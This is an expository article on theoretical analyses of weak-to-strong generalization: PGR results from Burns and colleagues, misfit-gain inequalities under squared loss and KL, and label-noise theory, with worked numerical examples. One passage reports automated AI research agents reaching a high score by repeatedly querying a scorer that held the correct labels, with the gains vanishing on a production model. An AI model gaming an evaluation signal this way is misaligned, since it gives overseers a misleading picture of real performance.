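# Theoretical analyses of weak-to-strong generalization: when a student model provably surpasses its supervisor

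## What is claimed, and what must be known to judge it

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model, trained only on a less capable model's answers, becomes more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and found it across a wide range of tasks. Since 2024, theorists have tried to work out when it must happen and how large the improvement must be. Most of the interest comes from AI safety. Developers steer language models largely through human judgments of their outputs, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Once a model writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow, the people judging it are the less capable party, and it matters greatly whether training on their flawed judgments still brings out good behaviour.

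The *supervisor*, which is a weaker model or a person, answers each of a set of inputs. These answers are called *weak labels*, and some of them are wrong. The *student* is a stronger model that has usually been through pretraining, a long stage in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In a shorter second stage, called fine-tuning, an algorithm adjusts the student to match the weak labels as closely as possible, using no other labels.

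Nothing in that procedure obviously favours correct answers over the supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor itself is the function that matches the weak labels perfectly, and Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data a student that simply fits the labels should end up imitating it exactly. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes a small case where this can happen. The supervisor is a pair of crude rules for classifying documents: label a document positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise give no label. A student that only counts words can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then agrees with every weak label but has learned nothing beyond the two rules. With the same labels, a student that instead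 fits a simple linear rule on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns text into a list of numbers, improves on the two rules and does reasonably well even on documents that contain neither word.

### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label examples it had not seen. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those weak labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to measure its performance with perfect supervision, called the *strong ceiling*.

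To compare results across tasks they defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches its ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. A side experiment on image recognition supplies real numbers. The supervisor was AlexNet, a network from 2012, with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student had learned from images without any labels during pretraining. It reached 60.7% when Burns and colleagues trained it on AlexNet's labels, and 63.7% on correct ones. So it recovered 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1, a PGR of about 58%. A more powerful student reached 64.2% under the same supervisor, which is clearly the better result, and yet its PGR was only 41.5%, because its ceiling was 74.9%. PGR measures how much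 of a student's own potential the weak labels brought out. And since the ceiling requires correct labels, nobody can compute PGR for a task on which only weak labels exist.

The results varied widely by task. The first family consisted of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all turned into yes/no questions. On these, plain fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with the largest students. In chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best next move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. A student can also beat its supervisor and still be worse than it was before training. Burns and colleagues found that some chess students with much weaker supervisors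 did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

The last family was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Developers use such predictors to train assistants, so this task is the closest of the three to the worry that motivates the subject. It also gave the poorest results, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

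It also made a difference when training stopped. On reward modelling, with a large gap between supervisor and student, accuracy on the correct labels often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had gone through the data once. It had not yet seen any example twice, so memorized examples can't explain the fall. The student was picking up its supervisor's way of being wrong. Stopping at the best moment would have added around 5 points of PGR in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment takes correct labels, and Burns and colleagues call it cheating. The legitimate version, which stops according to agreement with held-out weak labels, captured roughly a third of the benefit on the language tasks. (Theory has since caught up with the observation: Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*,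 warn that too much optimization on weak labels can undermine the student's generalization.)

A change to the training target had a much larger effect. With the *confidence loss*, the student no longer trains towards the weak label alone. Its target is a blend,

(1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no,

with α rising to 0.75 for the largest students early in training. Where the student already leans against its supervisor, the blend pushes it further the same way. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, Burns and colleagues saw the median PGR on language tasks go from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with it. Nothing in the formula refers to the truth, so the method can only help if the student's leanings are mostly right to begin with.

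EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the language experiments with open models, using one with half a billion parameters to supervise another with eight billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), and the original experiments had also shown little effect at those sizes. In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to look for better methods on a dataset of chat preferences (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods on small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. However, they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scorer that held the correct labels, which a supervisor would not have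 on tasks beyond its ability. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, it improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise.

The effect is real and easy to reproduce, but its size varies so widely that past averages are a poor guide to how large it will be for the next model. Theory would have to provide a better way to predict it.

### What a theorem can say about a student

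For an input x, y(x) is the correct label, s(x) is the supervisor's label and f(x) is the student's. The *true error* of either model is the share of inputs on which its label differs from y. The student's error on the weak labels, or *misfit*, is the share on which f differs from s. Training reduces the misfit, but the goal is a low true error. The *gain* is the supervisor's true error minus the student's.

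The student's gain over its supervisor depends on both the misfit between them and how much of that misfit corrects the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor gets 20 of 100 yes/no questions wrong, and the student disagrees with it on 15. If 12 of those disagreements are corrections and 3 are new mistakes, the student gets 20 − 12 + 3 = 11 questions wrong. If 5 are corrections and 10 are new mistakes, it gets 25 wrong, which is worse than its supervisor. Someone who has only the weak labels sees 15 disagreements in both cases. Much of the theory consists of finding assumptions under which most disagreements must be corrections.

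Many of those assumptions concern the *student class*, the set of functions that the student's training can choose from. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) assumes that pretraining fixes a representation h, which turns each input x into a vector of features h(x), and that fine-tuning trains only a last layer on top. If that layer is linear, the student class consists of all functions of the form w·h(x), and training picks the weights w. The student cannot learn any other function, however good the labels are.

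Practitioners do train models by adjusting only the last layer, and Burns and colleagues saw qualitatively similar gains when they did this. But their main experiments adjusted the whole network. On a subset of the language tasks, training only the last layer on correct labels gave an average accuracy of 72%, against 82% for full fine-tuning. A theorem about last layers therefore describes a somewhat weaker student than the one a developer would deploy.

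An *error bound* guarantees that the student's true error is at most some quantity, provided certain assumptions hold. For numerical predictions, with error measured by squared differences instead of counted mistakes, Charikar and colleagues prove that the student's true error is at most the supervisor's true error minus the misfit. The proof makes three assumptions. The true function lies in the student class (*realizability*). The class is convex, so any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it. Training finds the function in the class that best fits the weak labels over the entire distribution of inputs, not just over a sample. A second version drops realizability and allows a finite sample, but its bound has extra error terms and holds only with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the training data.

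A bound like this describes average error over inputs drawn the same way as the training inputs. A student can satisfy it and still be wrong on a rare input where an error does serious damage, or on a kind of input that the training data never contained. If an assumption fails, the student may still improve, but the bound gives no information about whether it will. Some of the quantities involved, such as the distance between the true function and the student class, are also hard to estimate because they depend on correct labels, and the weak supervisor was used because correct labels were scarce.

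### Why the supervisor's errors are not random noise

Machine learning already had a theory of learning from wrong labels, and its classic result is encouraging. Suppose a random process flips each correct yes/no label with the same probability η, below one half. A classifier with true error R disagrees with a noisy label in two ways. Where the classifier is right, it disagrees if the label flipped (probability η), and where it is wrong, it disagrees if the label did not flip (probability 1 − η). In total,

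error on noisy labels = η(1 − R) + (1 − η)R = η + (1 − 2η)R.

This rises steadily with R, so the classifier that best fits the noisy labels also best fits the correct ones. With η = 0.2, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the noisy labels, and a classifier with 10% true error disagrees with 26%. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) extends the result to flip probabilities that vary from input to input, as long as some classifier in the class is perfect on the correct labels and the flip probability is below one half at every input.

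A supervisor does not satisfy that last condition, because it is a fixed function that always gives the same answer for the same input. As Lang and colleagues point out, no outside process corrupts the labels, so the chance of a wrong label at each input is either 0 or 1. If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of inputs, the perfect classifier still disagrees with 20% of the weak labels, but an exact copy of the supervisor disagrees with none. Fitting the weak labels as well as possible now favours the copy over the perfect classifier.

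More general theories of label noise do cover this case, but they guarantee little, and any theorem that guarantees more must make further assumptions. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) measure how much signal the noisy labels carry about the correct label at each input. The signal is zero wherever the most likely noisy label is wrong, which for a fixed supervisor means every input it gets wrong. Suppose again that this is 20% of inputs, with two possible labels. Then no learning rule can guarantee, across all problems of this kind, an error less than 10 percentage points above the best possible. For ordinary training that ignores the noise, Zhu and colleagues prove that the error is at most 20 points above the best possible, plus a term that shrinks with more data. A copy of the supervisor would also meet this guarantee, because the supervisor's own error rate is 20%.

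Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of error matters. In one experiment on science questions, they built supervisors that used only some of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce them perfectly, and it barely improved on them. When they instead trained the student on correct labels flipped at random to match those supervisors' accuracy, it did far better than its labels. In a more extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, which made copying trivial, and the average PGR with plain fine-tuning dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002.

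The course of training also depends on the kind of error. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes image classifiers trained with 40% of the labels flipped at random. They first learn the true labels, even for many of the mislabelled images, and memorize the wrong labels only later. Burns and colleagues found that the student learns errors much faster when they follow an easy rule, such as a wrong label on all the longest prompts.

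Errors from a real weak model fall in between. In the main experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suspect that the errors of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to fit, but they concede that human errors may be much easier for a future model to imitate.

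Two supervisors with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different students. To decide whether a theorem supports trust in a particular model, someone has to find out, roughly in this order:

1. Can the student represent the truth? If nothing in the student class comes close to the correct labels, training cannot get there.
2. Can it represent the supervisor's errors? If it can, an exact copy is among the options, and it fits the weak labels better than the truth does.
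3. How are wrong and right labels arranged in the data? A student that treats similar inputs alike will struggle to keep a mistake when most of the neighbouring inputs carry correct labels.
4. Are the errors chance or systematic? Chance errors tend to cancel over many examples, while a consistent rule is something the student can learn.
5. What did pretraining supply? Weak labels may be enough to point a student to a distinction it already draws, and far too poor to teach it a new one.

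## Bounding the gain by misfit under squared loss

For numerical predictions, such as the solubility of a molecule, knowing what the student can represent helps a lot in estimating the gain. Charikar and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gain is at least as large as the misfit, which is the disagreement between the student and its supervisor. The result is appealing because misfit can be measured without correct labels. But whether the disagreement reflects a gain or a loss can depend on realizability, which can't be checked from weak labels.

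### The inequality and its proof

For any two functions a and b, let

D(a, b) = the average of (a(x) − b(x))² over all inputs x.

So D(s, y) is the supervisor's true error, D(f, y) is the student's true error and D(f, s) is the misfit. The theorem is

D(f, y) ≤ D(s, y) − D(f, s).

It needs a convex student class, realizability and exact minimization of the misfit. The supervisor can be any function at all.

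The theorem can be understood geometrically if each function is a point and D is the squared distance between points. The student class is a region that contains y, and s usually lies outside it. Training finds f, the point of the region nearest to s, called the projection of s onto the region. Because the region is convex, the lines from f to s and from f to y meet at a right angle or a wider one. The side from s to y is opposite that angle, so its square is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which is the theorem's inequality.

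Written out, with E[·] for the average over inputs, the proof goes as follows.

1. Take a small step from the student towards the truth: f_t = f + t(y − f), with t between 0 and 1. Both f and y are in the class, so by convexity f_t is too.
2. No function in the class is closer to s than f is, so D(f_t, s) ≥ D(f, s).
3. Since f_t − s = (f − s) + t(y − f), the left side expands to D(f, s) + 2t·E[(f − s)(y − f)] + t²·D(f, y). Subtracting D(f, s) from both sides and dividing by t leaves 2·E[(f − s)(y − f)] + t·D(f, y) ≥ 0.
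4. This is true however small t is, so E[(f − s)(y − f)] ≥ 0. (This is the claim about the angle.)
5. Expand the supervisor's error in the same way, using y − s = (y − f) + (f − s). It equals D(f, y) + D(f, s) + 2·E[(f − s)(y − f)], and the last term is not negative. So D(s, y) ≥ D(f, y) + D(f, s), which rearranges to the theorem.

If the class is linear, as it is when training adjusts only a linear last layer, the student can also move directly away from the truth and stay inside the class. The average in step 4 must therefore be 0, and the gain equals the misfit. In a class that is convex but not linear, the gain can exceed the misfit. Suppose there is one input, the student can output anything from 0 to 1, the correct answer is 0 and the supervisor answers 2. The student outputs 1, the closest it can get to 2. Its misfit is 1, but the error falls from 4 to 1, a gain of 3.

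The proof fails without convexity. If the student can output only 0 or 3, while the correct answer is still 0 and the supervisor's answer is still 2, exact training makes the student choose 3, because 3 is closer to 2. The student's error is then 9, compared with the supervisor's 4, even though it could have output the correct answer. Fully fine-tuned neural networks do not generally form a convex class, because a weighted average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any single network of the same shape. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) notes that student classes are usually not convex in practice. However, when Charikar and colleagues made the class non-convex by adding a nonlinear function after the last layer, the gain still followed the misfit for all three functions they tried.

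The theorem also requires exact minimization, but many training methods deliberately keep a model from fully fitting its labels. Ridge regression, for example, penalizes large weights, which pulls predictions towards zero. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example the theorem does not cover, in which the correct answer is 1 and the student always outputs half of the label it receives. If the supervisor answers 1, the student outputs 0.5 and does worse than its supervisor, even though the truth is in the student's class. If the supervisor wrongly answers 2, the student outputs 1 and is correct.

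### Three inputs

A numerical example shows the role of realizability. Suppose there are three equally likely inputs, A, B and C. The student can output anything on A and on B, but its features force it to output 0 on C. The correct answers are (3, 1, 0) and the supervisor's answers are (2, 3, 4).

The supervisor's error is (1 + 4 + 16)/3 = 7. The student gets as close to the weak labels as it can by copying them on A and B and outputting 0 on C, which gives (2, 3, 0). Its misfit is 16/3, all of it from C, and its true error is (1 + 4 + 0)/3 = 5/3. The gain is 7 − 5/3 = 16/3, which equals the misfit, as expected for a linear class.

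Two small changes produce very different outcomes:

| Student's output on C | Truth | Supervisor | Trained student | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| must be 0 | (3, 1, 0) | (2, 3, 4) | (2, 3, 0) | 7 | 16/3 | 5/3 | 16/3 |
| free | (3, 1, 0) | (2, 3, 4) | (2, 3, 4) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| must be 0 | (3, 1, 4) | (2, 3, 4) | (2, 3, 0) | 5/3 | 16/3 | 7 | −16/3 |

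In the original case, the student avoided the supervisor's mistake on C because it could not output 4 there, not because it detected the mistake. It could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes on A and B and did so in full, and those two mistakes make up its entire remaining error. The supervisor's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the student's. A supervisor that answers (7, 3, 1) also has an error of 7, but almost all of it is on A and B, so its student has an error of 20/3 instead of 5/3.

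Giving the student freedom on C makes it more capable, but the gain disappears because the student now copies every one of the supervisor's answers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that this must happen whenever the supervisor's function is in the student class. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the student is no worse than its supervisor. A larger student class is more likely to contain the truth, but also more likely to contain the supervisor's mistakes. The theorem therefore guarantees a gain only when the class is large enough to fit the truth but too small to fit the mistakes. A very large network that can adjust all its weights may well fit both.

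The last row of the table is more worrying. Here the correct answer on C is 4, so the supervisor was right and the student cannot follow it. The student's error rises from 5/3 to 7, but the inputs, the weak labels, the trained student and the misfit of 16/3 are the same as in the original case. Someone who has only those cannot tell a large improvement from an equally large deterioration.

### How far the truth may lie outside the class

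Between those two cases the outcome changes smoothly. If the correct answer on C is v, the supervisor's squared error there is (4 − v)² and the student's is v². The errors on A and B are the same for both, so the gain is

((4 − v)² − v²)/3 = (16 − 8v)/3.

It is positive if v is below 2 and negative if v is above 2. For any linear student class and exact fitting, Li and Cai prove that

gain = (the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent) − ε,

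where ε is the error of the best function in the class, and so the error the student would have if it trained on correct labels over the whole distribution. In other words, the student sheds some of its supervisor's error and pays for its own blind spots. Under realizability ε is 0 and there is nothing to pay.

They also write the gain as the misfit minus 2·E[y(s − f)]. The misfit can be measured, but the other term depends on the correct labels. To show that no method can determine the sign of the gain reliably without those labels, they construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisor and trained student. The misfit is 1 in both, but the gain is 3 in one and −1 in the other. Any procedure that uses no correct labels, even with unlimited inputs and trial students, will get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. In both worlds a student trained on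 correct labels would beat the supervisor, so the negative gain doesn't come from a student that is too weak for the task.

Some outside knowledge of ε can establish whether the gain is positive. A bound that Li and Cai give for linear classes places the gain within 2√(ε × misfit) of the misfit, so the gain must be positive if the misfit is more than four times ε. In the three-input example, ε is v²/3 and the misfit is 16/3, so this condition becomes v < 2, the same threshold as before. A developer could perhaps estimate ε from similar tasks that have correct labels, though the estimate becomes less reliable as the tasks become less similar. Alternatively, the developer could collect some correct labels for the task itself. The number needed to establish the sign of the gain grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels.

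The second theorem of Charikar and colleagues covers any convex class, not just a linear one. If the student fits n weak labels, all functions involved have bounded outputs, and ε is again the error of the best function in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ

D(f, y) ≤ D(s, y) − D(f, s) + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼).

C measures how complex the student class is, and O(·) means "at most a constant times". To derive the √ε term, they apply the original theorem to the best function in the class, as if it were the truth, and then add the cost of moving from that function to the real truth. With unlimited data the extra cost works out as

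2ε + 2√(ε × supervisor's error) + 2√(ε × D(f, best function in the class)).

The terms with n appear because a student trained on a sample can fit it perfectly and still miss the best fit to the whole distribution.

All the extra terms vanish in the limit, but slowly. Halving the data terms takes sixteen times as many weak labels because of the fourth root, and an ε of only 0.01 can add on the order of 0.1 to the bound because of the square root. The bound is of no use when ε is large. In the last row of the table, ε is 16/3 and the bound is about 18.9, while the student's actual error is 7 and the supervisor's is 5/3. The bound is correct there but gives no reason to prefer the student.

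Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop convexity and realizability altogether. They average over the randomness in how the supervisor came about, for instance over the datasets it might have trained on. Their inequality for squared loss is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + 2√(student's error × R),

with every error averaged in this way. R is the average squared gap between the student's prediction and the mean prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. If the student lands on that mean, R is 0 and the gain is at least the misfit. Intuitively, it has then averaged away the accidents of its particular supervisor.

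The drawback of the weaker assumptions is that R can be large. If there is only one possible supervisor, the mean is that supervisor and R is just the misfit. In the last row of the table, the extra term is then 2√(7 × 16/3), or about 12.2, which is more than twice the misfit, so the bound no longer guarantees a gain. Xu and colleagues prove that R vanishes, while the misfit stays positive, for a very large student in a ridge regression model. But the supervisors in that model are nearly pure noise, because the random part of their weights grows with the number of features while the systematic part stays bounded. The result therefore explains well how a student removes chance errors, but not how it could correct a supervisor's fixed, consistent mistakes.

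Even if realizability holds exactly, the misfit gives only the size of the student's improvement over the supervisor, not the student's remaining error. In the original case, where the correct answer on C is 0, the gain is 16/3 whatever the correct answers on A and B are. The trained student has zero error if those answers are 2 and 3, but an error of 100/3 if they are 12 and 3. Calculating the student's error from the gain requires knowing the supervisor's error, and measuring that takes correct labels.

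### How well misfit predicts the gain in experiments

Charikar and colleagues first tested the inequality on artificial tasks with known correct labels. A random five-layer network turned each input into 16 features, and each task was a linear function of those features. The supervisor used a two-layer network and the student an eight-layer one, and the researchers pretrained both on 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each. For each of 100 new tasks, they fitted the supervisor's last layer to correct labels and the student's last layer to the supervisor's labels. On fresh inputs, the gain and the misfit were almost equal across the tasks, for misfits up to about 0.3.

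In one version, the student had the true features, so every task was realizable. A close match between gain and misfit is nearly guaranteed there, since for a linear class the proof makes them equal apart from sampling and optimization error. Two other versions are more informative. In one, the student had learned its own features, and in the other, it had a copy of the true network with a little noise in its weights. Realizability did not hold exactly in either, but gain and misfit still matched closely, presumably because the student's features were good enough to keep ε small.

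For a harder test on real data, Charikar and colleagues used three datasets of molecular properties (ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop). The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules for 100 passes through the data. The eight supervisors were two-layer networks of different widths, pretrained for only two passes. The researchers again trained only a linear last layer of each model for the task itself. They report that the misfit accurately characterizes the gain, and that two regression tasks on text, scoring pupils' essays and rating French reviews of public services, largely follow the same trend.

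Their tables show how much slack there is in that description. If the assumptions of the original theorem held, the student's true error would be at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. On Lipop, which concerns how readily molecules dissolve in fats, it was higher for every one of the eight supervisors:

| Supervisor's width | Supervisor's error − misfit | Student's true error | Excess |
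|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | 0.156 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 0.082 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | 0.068 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

These are averages over three ways of splitting the data. The misfit overstated the gain each time, and by the most for the supervisor that produced the best student. On ESOL, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was negative for four of the eight supervisors, although a squared error cannot be negative. With the widest supervisor, the difference was −0.89, while the student's true error was 1.39. Charikar and colleagues infer that the extra terms in their second theorem are not negligible here. Mulgund and Pabbaraju, who extend the inequality to other loss functions, also found misfits larger than the gains on real datasets.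 They attributed much of the discrepancy to a failure of the realizability assumption, since their students made appreciable errors even after training on correct labels.

The bound may still rank students correctly when its numerical value is wrong. Charikar and colleagues propose that someone who has trained one student from each of several supervisors should deploy the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. This rule picks the best student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv it picks the fourth-best of eight, with a true error of 5.00 compared with 3.84 for the best. The ranking was broadly right on all three datasets.

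The rule has a practical weakness, however. It needs each supervisor's true error, and so it needs inputs with correct labels. Anyone who has those can run the students on the same inputs and measure their errors directly, with no theorem and no assumption of realizability. The rule saves work mainly when a trustworthy figure for the supervisor's error already exists and the labels behind it are out of reach. (Li and Cai treat the choice among supervisors more fully, in terms of which errors the student inherits.)

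In the most instructive experiment, Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in the artificial tasks, making the eight-layer network the supervisor and the two-layer network the student. The supervisor was now close to the truth, so where the two disagreed, the student was usually wrong. The plots were mirror images of the earlier ones. A misfit of 0.3 went with a loss of about 0.3, and the largest losses were around 0.7. This is the same pattern as in the last row of the three-input table, now shown on a hundred tasks.

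Losses also occurred in the original roles, with the two-layer network supervising the eight-layer one, when Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one, and training it on the smaller network's labels led to losses of up to about 0.3. They conclude that the quality of a model's representation, and not its expressive power alone, should decide which of two models counts as the strong one. A large student with little pretraining in the relevant area may be the weaker model without anyone having noticed, and a large misfit is then a warning.

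## Bounding the gain by misfit for classifiers and language models

Most weak-to-strong experiments on language models involve classification, in which a model gives each possible answer a probability. The usual training loss is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the labelled answer. The squared-loss theorem does not cover this case, because cross-entropy is not a squared distance and the usual last layer of a classifier does not form a convex class. Mulgund and Pabbaraju solve the first problem fully and the second approximately, but their guarantee requires an unusual training loss that swaps the roles of the student and the supervisor.

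### Replacing squared distance

For a yes/no question, let p be the true probability of yes and q the model's. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

KL(p, q) is 0 if q = p and positive otherwise. The expected cross-entropy equals KL(p, q) plus a term that depends only on p, so an improvement in q lowers both by the same amount. Unlike squared distance, KL depends on the order of its arguments. For example, KL(0.9, 0.5) is 0.37, but KL(0.5, 0.9) is 0.51.

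Squared error and KL both belong to a family called *Bregman divergences*. Take a function ψ whose graph curves upwards everywhere, draw the tangent at b, and measure how far the graph lies above that tangent at a:

D_ψ(a, b) = ψ(a) − ψ(b) − ψ′(b)(a − b).

If ψ(a) = a², this is a² − b² − 2b(a − b), which simplifies to (a − b)². If ψ(a) = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a), the slope at b is log(b/(1 − b)), called the log-odds or *logit* of b, and the expression simplifies to KL(a, b).

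Now let KL(a, b) also stand for the average over all inputs. The theorem of Mulgund and Pabbaraju covers every well-behaved Bregman divergence, and for KL it becomes

KL(y, f) ≤ KL(y, s) − KL(f, s).

As before, the gain is at least the misfit. The student class must be convex and contain the truth, and training must find the function in it that minimizes KL(f, s). The proof is the projection argument again, with a version of the law of cosines that holds for these divergences:

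KL(y, s) = KL(y, f) + KL(f, s) + E[(y − f)(logit f − logit s)].

As with squared loss, taking a small step towards the truth shows that the last term cannot be negative. Dropping that term gives the theorem.

The realizability assumption is slightly stricter here than for squared loss, because the theorem requires y to be a probability strictly between 0 and 1. This suits ambiguous questions, but a question with a definite answer, where y is 0 or 1, is covered only as a limiting case.

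### The order of the arguments

Ordinary training uses the weak label in place of the correct one and minimizes KL(s, f), where s is the supervisor and f is the student. The theorem requires the opposite order, KL(f, s), often called *reverse KL*.

For example, suppose the student's features are the same for two equally likely inputs, A and B, so it must give both the same probability of yes. The supervisor assigns yes a probability of 0.9 on A and 0.2 on B. Ordinary training makes the student output the average of these probabilities, 0.55. Reverse KL makes it average the logits instead, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The supervisor's odds are 9 and 1/4, so their geometric mean is 1.5 and the student outputs 0.6.

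| True probability of yes (on A and B) | Supervisor's error | Error with reverse KL | Gain | Error with ordinary KL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.428 | 0.081 | 0.347 | 0.045 | 0.382 |
| 0.8 | 0.438 | 0.092 | 0.347 | 0.138 | 0.301 |

All errors are KL divergences from the truth. The reverse-KL student's misfit is 0.347, and its gain exactly equals this misfit, whatever the true probability is. Ordinary training produces a better student in the first row and a worse one in the second. So reversing the loss makes the gain predictable, but it does not always produce a better student.

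In the first row, both students have much lower loss than the supervisor but are less accurate. The likelier answer to both questions is no. The supervisor leans towards yes on A and no on B, so it is right 50% of the time on average. Both students lean towards yes on both inputs, so they are right only 40% of the time. Mulgund and Pabbaraju expect accuracy to improve along with the loss in practice, but note that the theory does not guarantee it.

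### Classes that are not convex

A standard classifier computes a linear function of its features and then converts the result to a probability with an S-shaped curve. The average of two such curves that rise in different places rises in two steps. No single curve of this kind can match that shape, so this class of functions is not convex.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid assuming convexity by training k last layers, or *heads*, on the same features and using a weighted average of their probabilities as the student's output. With c possible answers, the gain is then at least the misfit minus an error term of order √(c/k), so halving the error term takes four times as many heads. The result still requires realizability, and the heads must not give probabilities too close to zero.

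They used 100 heads in their experiments. On artificial tasks, the gain and the misfit were almost equal, though the match was noisier with 100 possible answers. They then had the smallest GPT-2 language model supervise three larger ones on four text datasets. Every student had a lower loss than its supervisor, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit overstated the gain. To check that a failure of realizability explains this, they scored both models against the best student trained on correct labels, instead of against the correct labels. The gain and the misfit were then much closer, but a developer without correct labels could not run the same check.

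For ordinary training there is also a guarantee, of a less useful kind. The logits of a standard classifier do form a convex class if its last layer is linear. Applying the general theorem to logits instead of probabilities gives

KL(f, y) ≤ KL(s, y) − KL(s, f),

provided the truth is in the class. The misfit on the right is the one that ordinary training minimizes. But the truth now comes second in the error, so if the correct answer is certainly yes and the student leaves any room for doubt, its error is infinite.

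Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently prove the reverse-KL inequality and extend it to finite samples. With n weak labels and a convex class that need not contain the truth, the inequality has extra terms of order √ε and 1/√n, where ε is the error the student would have after training on correct labels. Halving the 1/√n term takes four times as many labels, compared with sixteen times as many in the squared-loss theorem.

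Yao and colleagues also compared the losses on preference data about harmless and helpful replies. Among GPT-2 models, students trained with reverse KL were more accurate than those trained with ordinary KL in all 12 settings. They suggest that reverse KL makes the student concentrate on answers the supervisor is confident about and ignore the supervisor's small probabilities, which are unreliable. They add that the same tendency may amplify extreme noise or the supervisor's biases. This would be a serious problem if the supervisor were confidently wrong.

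### Bounds that hold for any student

The results so far say when a student must improve. A different bound limits how far any student can move from its supervisor's performance, in either direction. In the paper that warns against too much optimization on weak labels, Yao and colleagues prove that

|KL(y, f) − KL(y, s)| ≤ C √KL(s, f).

They assume only that every model gives each answer a probability of at least some γ > 0, and do not require convexity or realizability. The bound holds because the two errors differ by an average of y log(s/f), summed over the possible answers. When all probabilities are at least γ, that logarithm can be large only if s and f are far apart, and a standard inequality bounds their distance by the square root of the KL divergence.

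This bound limits both how much the student can improve on its supervisor and how much worse it can do, but it doesn't determine whether the student gets better or worse. Training pushes KL(s, f) towards zero, and at zero the student performs exactly as well as its supervisor.

The constant C = (√2/γ) log(1/γ) is so large that the bound is nearly useless numerically. The reverse-KL paper gives γ = 0.001 for its own experiments, which makes C about 9,800. With a misfit of only 0.01, the bound allows the error to change by up to 980, although no error can exceed log(1/γ), or about 6.9. A sharper version of the cap on the gain has a constant of about 1,400, still far too large to be useful.

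However, experiments support the qualitative warning. Yao and colleagues used 4,000 comparisons of harmless and harmful replies to train students on a small model's labels, with more and more passes through the data. The students' accuracy fell towards their supervisor's. GPT-2-XL, the largest student, ended up below the 90.95% accuracy of its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model.

They also study *calibration*, which asks whether a model that says 80% is right 80% of the time. Their measure takes the average gap between the stated probability of an answer and how often that answer is correct when the model states that probability, and adds up these gaps over all possible answers. Their theorem says that this calibration error differs between student and supervisor by at most

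2√(1 − exp(−KL(s, f))).

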